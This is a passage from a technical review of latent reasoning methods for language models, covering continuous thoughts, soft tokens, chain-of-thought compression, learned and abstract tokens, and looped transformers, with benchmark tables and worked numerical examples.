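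### When should the model stop thinking?

In language mode, a model ends its reasoning by writing a token, but continuous thoughts never become tokens, so latent mode needs another way to stop. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that predicts from each thought whether to stop, and a fixed number of thoughts. The two worked about equally well, so they used the fixed number. In the main experiments, the model got six thoughts whether a problem took one step or five.

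The extra thoughts can waste time and also make answers worse. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, decoded an answer after each thought and found that models often reached the right answer early and then changed to a wrong one. In a Coconut model for ProsQA, later thoughts corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong, with little net gain. More thoughts still helped Coconut with arithmetic on average, raising its accuracy on GSM8K from 21.0 percent with four thoughts to 25.8 with five and 27.1 with six.

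The researchers then trained a small estimator to predict how much a model could still gain by continuing. If *G*ₜ is the expected accuracy after *t* thoughts and *K* is the maximum number, the remaining gain is

Ωₜ = max(*G*₁, …, *G*ₖ) − max(*G*₁, …, *G*ₜ), with *k* = *K*.

The estimator's only input is the thoughts so far, and the model gets fewer further thoughts when the prediction is low. This raised Coconut's accuracy from 71.7 to 78.9 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems, and used 11 percent fewer thoughts across the three test sets. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 27.1 to 27.7 percent, so stopping at the wrong time explains little of Coconut's deficit there.

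Reinforcement learning can also teach the model when to stop, by rewarding it for correct answers. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained by CODI's method, adding a small preference for shorter reasoning on easy problems. The average number of thoughts fell from six to fewer than two, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 50 percent. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) instead uses the question to set the number of thoughts before latent reasoning starts, and its training uses difficulty ratings from a DeepSeek model.

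More thoughts are harder to use well. In the experiments by Ning and colleagues, the model never used more thoughts than its original maximum, even though the reward encouraged longer reasoning on hard problems. When Hao and colleagues raised the number of thoughts per step from two to three on GSM8K, accuracy fell slightly and varied more between runs. The training loss jumped when three thoughts were added at once, especially at the last change of stage. Hao and colleagues suggest adding thoughts one at a time while removing fewer words, which would bring Coconut closer to the token-by-token schedule it came from.

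## What happens when the next thought is a mixture of words?

Soft tokens are averages of token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. Existing models can use these mixtures as input without the special training Coconut needs, but they mostly follow the most likely word and lose the others within a few layers. Adding noise reduces this problem and makes reinforcement learning possible. In most tests, the trained models do about as well as ordinary ones on a single attempt and slightly better when given many.

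### A soft token by hand

Suppose the toy model in the lamp problem gives "22" a probability of 0.6, "23" a probability of 0.3 and "24" the remaining 0.1. Suppose also that embeddings have only two numbers, and that these three are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 6). The soft token is

0.6 × (4, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (2, 6) = (2.6, 1.2).

Sampling would instead give the model one of the three embeddings. Over many runs these would average (2.6, 1.2), but no single run would receive that vector. Unlike a sampled token, the soft token reflects how confident the model is. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0, it would be (3.96, 0.02), almost the same as the embedding of "22".

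### Soft tokens without training

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces every token of a model's written reasoning with a soft token. It keeps only the 10 or 15 most likely candidates at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most likely token, the model switches to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

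The method needs no training because every soft token lies between the model's own embeddings. When the model is confident, the soft token is nearly identical to an ordinary input. Raw hidden states differ much more from the inputs the model usually receives. Zhang and colleagues fed them back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, without training it to use them. The model solved no problems from AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, and always kept generating until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

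Even soft tokens are unfamiliar enough that a long run can collapse into repetition. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a rule called Cold Stop, based on the entropy of the probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

Entropy is low when the model is confident. With natural logarithms, it is 0.90 for the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. If the threshold is 0.1, the second set of probabilities adds one to a counter and the first resets it to zero. Once the counter reaches a set number (the researchers tried 128 to 1,024), the software inserts the end marker.

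The table compares Soft Thinking with ordinary sampling. Each accuracy figure is an average over four maths and science benchmarks or three coding benchmarks.

| Model | Maths and science accuracy | Tokens saved | Coding accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 → 86.3 | 11.6% | 85.7 → 86.2 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 → 83.0 | 22.4% | 83.2 → 84.1 | 19.1% |
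| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 → 82.4 | 17.9% | 83.1 → 83.8 | 16.3% |

These gains are probably overstated. The researchers reported the stopping settings that gave the best results, and they counted tokens only for correct answers. Without Cold Stop, QwQ-32B scored 73.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 57.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, both below its ordinary scores of 76.9 and 62.0. On these two benchmarks, the mixtures helped only with the stopping rule, which the ordinary runs didn't use.

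Mixture of Inputs is a more cautious method from Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*. The model still samples and writes a token at each step, but its next input blends that token with the alternatives. The weight on token *i* is

*w*ᵢ = (*Hp*ᵢ + (β + 1 − *H*)*y*ᵢ) / (β + 1),

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, and β is a setting that favours the sampled token. *H* is again the entropy, but divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1.

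The blend is slight with a realistic vocabulary. If it has 150,000 tokens and β is 1, the lamp probabilities give an *H* of about 0.08. A model that samples "22" then puts more than 98 percent of the weight on that token, and the next input is (3.95, 0.05) instead of (4, 0).

Zhuang and colleagues tested four models with 27 to 49 billion parameters on competition maths, number puzzles, science questions and coding. Their method raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Plain mixtures, made from the probabilities alone, lowered the average score of three of the four models by 6 to 12 points. The method doesn't aim to save tokens, and it made generation about 4 percent slower.

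Part of this gain may also come from tuning. On the maths and the puzzles, the researchers reported each method's results at its best settings, and Mixture of Inputs had an extra setting, β, to tune. On the other two benchmarks, where they fixed the settings in advance, the average gain was 1.3 points.

### Why the likeliest word wins

Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft token lets a model explore several lines of reasoning at once. In their mathematical argument, they replace an average over many possible continuations with a single run on the averaged input. This works only if the model's response to a mixture of words is roughly the average of its responses to each word, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

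Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested whether models respond this way. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and ran steps from this set three times, once with the full mixture, once with only its most likely token, and once with only its second most likely token. The predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the most likely token and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second.

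That could be because most mixtures contain very little of the second token. So the researchers also selected steps where the top two tokens led in different directions and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens to see which words each layer favoured. In the first two or three layers, words linked to both tokens became more prominent. After that, the first token's words dominated and the second's faded.

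Wu and colleagues suggest that this comes from the transformer design and from training on next-token prediction. In ordinary text, every position holds exactly one token, so training doesn't teach the model to continue from two at once. The effect also reinforces itself, because if "22" dominates one mixture, the model continues from "22" and loses the "23" branch. The result resembles greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and tends to produce repetitive text. The top words in the soft reasoning overlapped more with a greedy run than ordinary samples did.

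To break this loop, Wu and colleagues added random noise with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. It draws a random number *g*ᵢ for each candidate and computes new weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp((*g*ᵢ + log *p*ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((*g*ₖ + log *p*ₖ)/τ).

Suppose the draws for "22", "23" and "24" are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, and the temperature τ is 0.5. The weights become about 0.23, 0.77 and 0.005, so "23" has the largest weight this time. Each candidate gets the largest weight exactly as often as a sampler would pick it, but the input also includes some of the others.

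| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 62.0 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, LiveCodeBench | 57.4 | 42.7 | 44.8 | 59.5 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| QwQ-32B, LiveCodeBench | 62.0 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, AIME 2024 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
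| Skywork-OR1-32B, LiveCodeBench | 62.4 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 64.2 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than ordinary sampling in five of the six rows, and adding noise more than made up the loss. Wu and colleagues used Zhang's software but describe the method without Cold Stop, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers.

The advantage of noisy soft tokens over ordinary sampling may depend on how long the model can reason. With responses capped at 4,096 tokens, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Multiplex Thinking* that noisy soft tokens raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 15.7 to 20.3 percent. When Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) allowed the same model 32,768 tokens in *SofT-GRPO*, the score went from 55.7 to 55.3 percent. The noisy soft tokens may therefore have helped in the first test mainly by letting the model finish before the cap.

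### Teaching a model to keep several options

A small model can learn to use the whole mixture if it is trained directly to do so. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the model puts a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list to make the smallest total that isn't negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1.

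An ordinary written solution lists the running totals of the correct choice: −2, −3, 1. Gozeten and colleagues instead trained the model to predict every total it could have reached at each step. After the first number, the target assigns a probability of one half each to 2 and −2. After the second, it assigns one quarter each to 3, 1, −1 and −3. The model gives a single answer only at the end. The loss compares the model's probabilities with these targets at every step, so each soft token gets its own error signal, unlike Coconut's thoughts.

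On lists of four numbers, a two-layer model scored 98.9 percent with this training, compared with 92.6 for Coconut and 84.9 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a four-layer model scored 93.4 percent with this training, 90.0 with Coconut and 68.5 with written reasoning. But keeping every option requires a large enough embedding. With only 16 numbers per embedding, a model trained to track all 16 sign combinations scored 55.3 percent on the number puzzle, while one that tracked the best eight scored 67.4.

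A transformer can therefore hold several options in one input, as *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) also proves for graph search. But these models were tiny, every running total had its own token, and a search program supplied the targets. Nobody has such targets for ordinary maths problems.

### How noise makes reinforcement learning possible

Reinforcement learning doesn't need targets for the intermediate steps. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the choices behind correct answers more likely. This works only if the attempts differ and the training software can calculate how likely each one was. Plain soft tokens meet neither condition, because the same question always produces the same sequence of mixtures.

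Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved both problems by adding Gaussian noise to the soft token. If *h* is the mixture and *h̃* is the noisy version that the model receives, the log-probability of that step is

−‖*h̃* − *h*‖² / 2σ² + a constant,

where σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose noise moves the lamp mixture from (2.6, 1.2) to (3.1, 0.9), and the model then gets the right answer. Training adjusts the weights so that next time the mixture itself lies closer to (3.1, 0.9). If the answer is worse than the other attempts, it moves away.

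This method needs no written solutions and doesn't have to send an error signal back through the whole chain of thoughts. Butt and colleagues could therefore train with up to 512 soft tokens per problem, compared with Coconut's six continuous thoughts.

Zheng and colleagues object that adding noise to the embedding makes it hard to work out which tokens should get the reward. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so many different sets of probabilities produce the same vector. They instead add Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability, which ties the reward to individual tokens. Their method is sensitive to its settings, and training collapsed when they raised the Gumbel temperature from 0.1 to 0.25. At 0.1, most soft tokens are already close to single words.

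A simpler option is to sample several tokens and average their embeddings. Tang and colleagues, Gozeten and colleagues, and *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) all use some form of this method. If three draws give "22", "22" and "23", the plain average is (2.67, 0.67), and the probability of those draws is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108. When the model is confident, the draws usually all agree, so the input is an ordinary token.

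### One attempt or many

Researchers usually report pass@1, the accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@32, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@32 rewards variety. The table shows results from Butt and colleagues for Llama 3.2 3B, trained separately on each benchmark's training problems. "Noisy single tokens" are almost pure embeddings of the most likely token with the same Gaussian noise added.

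| Training | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@32 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 96.8 | 38.0 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary tokens | 75.9 | 94.1 | 49.1 | 78.7 |
| Noisy single tokens | 76.7 | 97.4 | 48.5 | 81.5 |
| Soft tokens | 77.2 | 97.9 | 44.5 | 82.2 |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate on single attempts, but the model solved fewer problems when given 32 attempts (pass@32). Soft-token training avoided that loss, though it barely improved on the untrained model's pass@32. The noisy single tokens did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the noise rather than from mixing words.

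The models behind all of these scores wrote ordinary tokens at test time. This generally worked best, regardless of how the model had been trained. Butt and colleagues also found no benefit from using soft tokens at test time in a model trained on ordinary tokens, contrary to the Soft Thinking results.

Zheng and colleagues kept soft tokens at test time. Across three models and five maths benchmarks, their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 0.13 points on pass@1 and 2.19 points on pass@32. The pass@1 gain is negligible, and the pass@32 gain is consistent across the models but small, since solving one more AIME problem raises a model's average by about 0.7 points.

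Tang and colleagues report the largest gains on single attempts. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.6 percent, compared with 17.2 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. But noisy soft tokens reached 20.3 percent without any training. All methods were limited to 4,096 tokens. The gap between the two trained models was wider over many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, Tang and colleagues' model solved about 55 percent of the problems, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off around 40 percent.

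Averaging can also merge consecutive words rather than alternatives for the same position. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) applies this to written solutions. The method performed about as well as other latent methods on short solutions, but on long, realistic ones its accuracy was roughly 60 percent lower than that of written reasoning.

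## Can a written chain of thought be compressed into fewer tokens?

Compression methods try to keep what a written solution contributes to the answer while using fewer positions, by replacing the words with continuous thoughts, merged embeddings, or new tokens that have no meaning in human language. A soft token, by contrast, takes up as many positions as the word it replaces. On grade-school maths, eight positions can help a small model nearly as much as 25 written tokens. Accuracy usually falls as compression rises, especially when the method compresses the numbers.

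### One model as teacher and student

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame Coconut's gap to written reasoning on its staged curriculum, because anything the model fails to learn at one stage carries over into the next. In CODI, a single model is both teacher and student, and it works through each training problem twice:

1. As the teacher, it learns to write the full solution and then the answer. The teacher loss *T* covers every token of both.
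2. As the student, it reads the question, runs six continuous thoughts and learns to give the answer. The student loss *S* covers only the answer.
3. In both runs, the words "The answer is:" come just before the answer. A third loss, *D*, pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's.

If *t*ₗ and *s*ₗ are the teacher's and student's hidden states at the colon after layer *l*, and the model has *M* layers, then

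*D* = (1/*M*) Σ |*t*ₗ − *s*ₗ|,

and the total loss is α*T* + β*S* + γ*D*, where α, β and γ are fixed weights.

The colon is a good place to compare the runs because the model predicts the answer's first token from its hidden state there. Shen and colleagues use a simplified version of attention to show that the written steps add a shift to the state that the question alone would produce. The student has to reproduce that shift, but its six thoughts have no separate training targets.

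The teacher's text leaves out the last step of the solution. In the lamp problem with 10 loose lamps, the text includes 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 10 = 22, but not 22 × 2 = 44. If it included the 44, the teacher could copy that number, and its state at the colon would hold little about the reasoning. When the researchers kept the last step, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 31.7 percent. Without *D*, it fell to 24.5 percent.

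The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. The researchers trained each model once on solutions containing only equations and once on solutions in full sentences.

| Model and training text | No reasoning | CODI | Written reasoning | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2, sentences | 19.1 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, equations | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 25.4 |
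| Llama 3.2 1B, sentences | 30.9 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 68.8 |

CODI uses eight positions, counting the two markers around the thoughts. For GPT-2, this is 3.1 times shorter than reasoning written as equations and 7.8 times shorter than reasoning written as sentences, and it makes the model 2.7 and 5.9 times as fast, respectively. The higher ratio somewhat overstates what latent reasoning contributes, because writing equations instead of sentences already cuts GPT-2's solutions from 62 tokens to 25 and raises its accuracy by nine points.

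Aswal and colleagues reproduced CODI's GPT-2 result. Their retrained model scored 41.8 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for written reasoning. Removing the latent thoughts at test time lowered the score to 25.6 percent, so the model does use them. On the larger Llama model, CODI scores clearly lower than written reasoning.

Similar methods can work for models that also read images. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses as few as three continuous thoughts and reports a tenfold cut in inference time compared with written reasoning. Unlike CODI, it gives each thought its own training target.

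### Choosing a compression rate

CODI always uses six thought vectors, while other methods use more vectors for longer written solutions. In *Compressed Chain of Thought*, Cheng and Van Durme (2024) run a model over a question and its written solution, and keep the hidden states at a small fraction of the solution's positions, such as one in ten. They then train one copy of the model to produce those states from the question alone, and a second copy to answer from the question and the states.

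On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B scored 31.5 percent when it wrote out the full solution, taking an average of 8.10 seconds per question. With no reasoning, it scored 8.9 percent in 0.33 seconds. With compressed reasoning, it scored 17.9 percent in 0.78 seconds at a compression rate of 10, and 15.1 percent in 0.49 seconds at a rate of 20. Both compressed versions were at least ten times as fast as writing the full solution, but they closed less than half of the accuracy gap between that and no reasoning.

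The drop in accuracy seems to come from generating the states, since a model given the true states answered as well as it did with the full text. That was an easy test, though, because the model had computed the true states from the whole written solution, so they could contain finished results. Cheng and Van Durme suspect that accuracy stopped improving once they kept more than about one state in five because errors build up when the model generates the states itself.

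CoLaR, from Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, merges the embeddings of neighbouring tokens instead. At compression rate *c*, it combines each group of *c* embeddings into

(*e*₁ + … + *e*𝒸) / √*c*.

An ordinary average would divide the sum of the *c* embeddings by *c*. If the embeddings are unrelated and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*c*, so the merged vectors would be smaller than the inputs the model was trained on. Dividing by √*c* keeps the variance at σ². Using the ordinary average lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about three points at rate 2 and six points at rate 5.

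An added output layer learns to predict the next merged vector, and the usual output layer learns to predict one randomly chosen token from the group. When answering, the model takes each predicted vector as its next input until the usual output layer signals the end of the reasoning. Training uses random compression rates from 1 to 5, so the user can choose the rate in the prompt.

If a model with 16 layers writes a 60-token solution, it runs one forward pass for each position, and each position attends to itself and all earlier positions.

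| Rate | Reasoning positions | Passes saved | Layers run in sequence | Attention comparisons within the reasoning, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 60 | 0 | 960 | 1,830 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 480 | 465 |
| 5 | 12 | 48 | 192 | 78 |

The savings in attention computation grow faster than the compression rate. But the model loses serial depth, because at rate 5 it must do in 12 passes what it would otherwise do in 60. Merging also discards the order of tokens within a group because it sums their vectors, so "10 − 3" and "3 − 10" get the same vector if each is merged into one group.

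The next table shows CoLaR's accuracy in percent with Llama 3.2 1B. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and SVAMP and MultiArith have easier problems.

| Method | Positions on GSM8K | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 25.6 | 49.4 | 11.9 | 59.8 | 93.2 |
| CoLaR, rate 2 | 12.7 | 40.1 | 9.1 | 54.9 | 91.3 |
| CoLaR, rate 5 | 5.6 | 26.8 | 5.9 | 48.4 | 86.4 |
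| Coconut | 6.0 | 23.1 | 5.5 | 40.7 | 41.1 |

Compression reduces accuracy less on easy problems. At rate 5, the model lost only seven points of accuracy on MultiArith but almost half of its correct answers on GSM8K and GSM-Hard.

### Which words can go?

CoLaR compresses every part of a solution at the same rate. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this hurts accuracy by training one compressor and using it in two ways. With Qwen3-4B, compressing random groups of two to five tokens lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard from 54.7 to 17.3 percent. When they left the numbers as text and compressed only the words around them, accuracy was 51.8 percent. But this version kept about 80 percent of the original length, compared with about 30 percent for random groups, so some of the difference in accuracy comes from compressing less.

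*OneLatent* (2026) shows a similar pattern with more extreme compression. It replaces the whole solution with a single vector, which made outputs 11 times shorter on average and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percent across five benchmarks. The additional errors were mostly on arithmetic-heavy tests.

Xie and colleagues' full method selects what to compress during generation. A small decoder drafts the next few tokens, and a gate accepts as many as it rates reliable. The compressor then turns the accepted tokens into one vector, and the main model writes the rest as text. On Llama 3.2 1B, this cut the average reasoning length from 62 to 26 tokens, while accuracy fell from 56.9 to 54.1 percent. The small decoder still has to draft the words that the main model skips, but it takes little compute.

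In the same experiments, CoLaR scored only 17.2 percent on GSM8K at rate 2 when trained on solutions in full sentences, less than the 21.2 percent with no reasoning. Tan and colleagues report 40.4 percent for the same model with solutions of similar length. Their own version of CODI scored only 13.3 percent on Llama, while Shen and colleagues report 55.6 percent. These methods are hard to reproduce, so a low score reported for another group's method is weak evidence against it.

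### Learned codes

*Token Assorted*, by Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), compresses text into discrete codes. A network separate from the language model learns a codebook of 1,024 vectors. Its encoder turns 16 tokens of text into one vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in the codebook. Its decoder learns to reconstruct the 16 tokens from that entry and the question. Once this network is trained, the codes become new tokens in the language model's vocabulary.

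The language model then trains on solutions that begin with codes and continue in text. If the first 32 tokens of a 60-token solution are replaced with codes, the model writes two codes, 28 ordinary tokens and two markers. The length of the replaced part varies randomly between examples, from 0 to 256 tokens, so the model adapts to the codes without a curriculum.

Unlike most compression methods, this one raised accuracy. Across seven maths benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37.9 percent when codes replaced part of the written reasoning and 33.4 percent when all of it was written out. The smaller models also gained. But responses were only 17 percent shorter on average across the three model sizes. When Su and colleagues replaced the whole solution with codes, the 8B model's average fell to 15.0 percent, compared with 9.6 percent with no reasoning, so its accuracy evidently depends mostly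 on the reasoning that remains as text.

Su and colleagues argue that the decoder eases safety concerns about hidden reasoning because it can turn the codes back into text. But picking one of 1,024 codes conveys only 10 bits, while 16 tokens can carry about 240. For a given question, the decoder can tell apart at most 1,024 versions of a passage, so it fills in the missing details with likely text. A reader might learn from a code that the model is multiplying boxes by lamps, but if the model wrongly got 13 instead of 12, the decoder might still print 12. The decoded text also reflects how the compression network uses the code, which may differ from how the language model uses it.

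### Abstract tokens and reinforcement learning

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) use 64 new abstract tokens that don't stand for any particular text. Their model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before it responds.

The abstract tokens start out meaningless, and the first round of training puts them in random order. Each training sequence contains the question, a written solution, the abstract tokens and the response, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution but the response can't, so the solution can affect the response only through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. Next, the model generates abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct response. After three rounds of this warm-up, reinforcement learning rewards abstract sequences that lead to responses another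 model judges to be good.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The counts include the response.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 (1,205) | 44.9 (767) | 23.3 (3,981) |
| Written reasoning with reinforcement learning | 92.6 (1,671) | 51.5 (1,382) | 25.6 (9,343) |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 (118) | 41.9 (142) | 18.9 (2,849) |
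| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 (144) | 50.5 (174) | 24.4 (3,438) |

On MATH-500, the model scored within two points of written reasoning when it used abstract tokens, with less than a tenth of the tokens. But stepwise internalisation, which removes the written reasoning altogether, scored 88.6 percent with 169 tokens, so the abstract tokens may add only about two points. On AIME, the model wrote 3,438 tokens on average, of which at most 128 can be abstract, so it must have done most of its visible work in the response.

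The order of the abstract tokens matters, since shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6 to 82.8 percent. But there is no list of what each token means, and no decoder turns them back into text. Ramji and colleagues found that the model uses a few tokens very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words, but this pattern doesn't reveal what any of them means.

Reinforcement learning also helps methods that use vectors. Tan and colleagues rewarded CoLaR for correct answers and divided each reward among the steps of the attempt, so steps in shorter correct attempts got larger shares. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 52.4 percent while the reasoning shrank from 68 vectors to 18. Written reasoning reached 54.6 percent with 168 tokens.

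Some results with longer solutions are better still. Xie and colleagues tested Latent-GRPO, another method that trains continuous thoughts with reinforcement learning, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model averaged 41.7 percent on four maths and science benchmarks with about 1,650 reasoning steps, compared with 37.5 percent and about 5,470 steps when it was trained to reason in writing. Before reinforcement learning, the latent version was three points behind. However, the written baseline was weak, solving only 17 percent of AIME 2024 problems.

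### Shortening text that people can still read

A developer can also shorten the written reasoning. TokenSkip (2025) scores each token's importance with a separate classifier and trains the model to leave out the least important ones. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) takes the scores from the model itself. The shortened reasoning may be terse, but it is still written in words.

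*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) shortens a chain of thought without losing any of the text, including its grammar. It adds "supertokens" to the vocabulary, each of which stands for a fixed sequence of words. Software can expand supertokens into exactly the text they replaced, but Token Assorted's decoder can't do this with its codes. The paper tests the method on reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters, much larger than those in most work on latent compression.

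Comparisons between shortened text and latent compression have given mixed results. In tests by Xie and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, TokenSkip, which shortens the text, averaged 73.5 percent accuracy with 40 tokens, while CoLaR, which uses latent compression, averaged 50.7 percent with 37 positions. Their selective method scored 72.7 percent with 33. Tan and colleagues found that TokenSkip beat CoLaR on GSM8K with an 8B Llama model, by 78.2 to 71.9 percent, but used 113 tokens to CoLaR's 13. On MATH-500, CoLaR led by 12 points with far fewer positions.

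## How do looped transformers think longer before each word?

Looped transformers do extra computation before each token by passing the hidden state through the same layers several times. They don't need continuous thoughts or special tokens, and they can learn from ordinary text. Looping makes small models much better at reasoning for their size, but it doesn't let them store more facts. Some models also get worse when they run more loops than they did in training. Most looped language models still write a chain of thought on hard problems.

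### A core that runs many times

The Universal Transformer repeats a layer until a running score passes a threshold. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) notes that it can stop after a different number of steps at each position. According to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), training used an average over all the steps, weighted by their halting scores, plus a "ponder cost" that discouraged extra steps.

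Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a much larger looped model called Huginn, after a raven in Norse mythology. It has three parts:

1. The prelude, *P*, has two layers that turn the input tokens *x* into an internal representation *e*.
2. The core, *R*, has four layers that run *r* times and update a state *s*.
3. The coda, *C*, has two layers and the output matrix, and turns the final state into next-token probabilities *p*.

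In symbols, with *s*₀ drawn as random noise:

*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, …, *r*

*p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

Huginn has only eight distinct layers, but each token makes 2 + 4*r* + 2 layer passes in sequence, where *r* is the number of loops. With 32 loops, that makes 132 passes.

The core receives *e* again on every loop. It joins *e* and the current state end to end, and a learned matrix reduces the pair to the width of one vector. A toy version with single numbers shows why this matters. Suppose *e* is 11 for the lamp problem, and each loop halves the state and adds *e*. From a start of 0, the state goes to 11, 16.5 and 19.25. From a start of 40, it goes to 31, 26.5 and 24.25. Both runs approach 22, the number of lamps. If the core received *e* only at the start, the halving would bring every state closer to 0, and the question would eventually make almost no difference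 to the result.

The researchers drew the number of loops at random during training. The average was 32, but most draws were lower and a few were much higher. This trained the core to produce a usable state at many depths. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops.

The first two training runs failed. In the first, the tokens' hidden states became more alike with every loop until they were all the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops did no better than one. The third run succeeded with a different arrangement of normalisation layers and a lower learning rate.

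### Which tasks benefit from more loops?

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code. They also trained a matching model that ran the core only once, but stopped its training after 180 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent. On GSM8K, the models also wrote out their reasoning.

| Task | Twin, 180B tokens | Huginn, 180B tokens, 32 loops | Huginn, 800B tokens, 1 loop | Huginn, 800B tokens, 32 loops |
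|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 73.2 | 80.6 | 47.1 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 46.4 | 53.6 | 34.9 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 27.0 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag | 37.3 | 48.8 | 29.3 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

On GSM8K, Huginn scored nearly five times as high as its twin after the same number of training tokens. But Huginn runs 132 layers of computation per token and the twin runs 8, so the comparison shows how much loops help when the number of weights is held equal, but not when the amount of computation is. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. Huginn scored 42.1 percent on GSM8K, while the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with twice as many parameters, scored 7.3 percent. OLMo-2 7B, which trained on five times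 as much data as Huginn, scored 66.2 percent.

Easy tasks stop improving after fewer loops than hard ones. Geiping and colleagues report that HellaSwag comes close to its peak with 8 loops, while GSM8K keeps improving with more. But their results also show the HellaSwag score rising from 48.7 to 65.2 percent between 16 and 32 loops, which conflicts with a peak near 8. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later reported 66.3 percent with 16 loops and 66.7 with 32, so the jump probably comes from a change in the scoring rule.

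Huginn also benefits from more loops when the prompt contains more solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50. The model seems to use the extra loops to process more of its context.

### Ouro's exit gate

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on nearly ten times as much text, 7.7 trillion tokens. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Each model runs its whole stack of layers four times per token, with no separate prelude or coda layers. This makes 96 layer steps per token for the smaller model and 192 for the larger one. The researchers started with eight loops but cut this to four because the training loss kept spiking.

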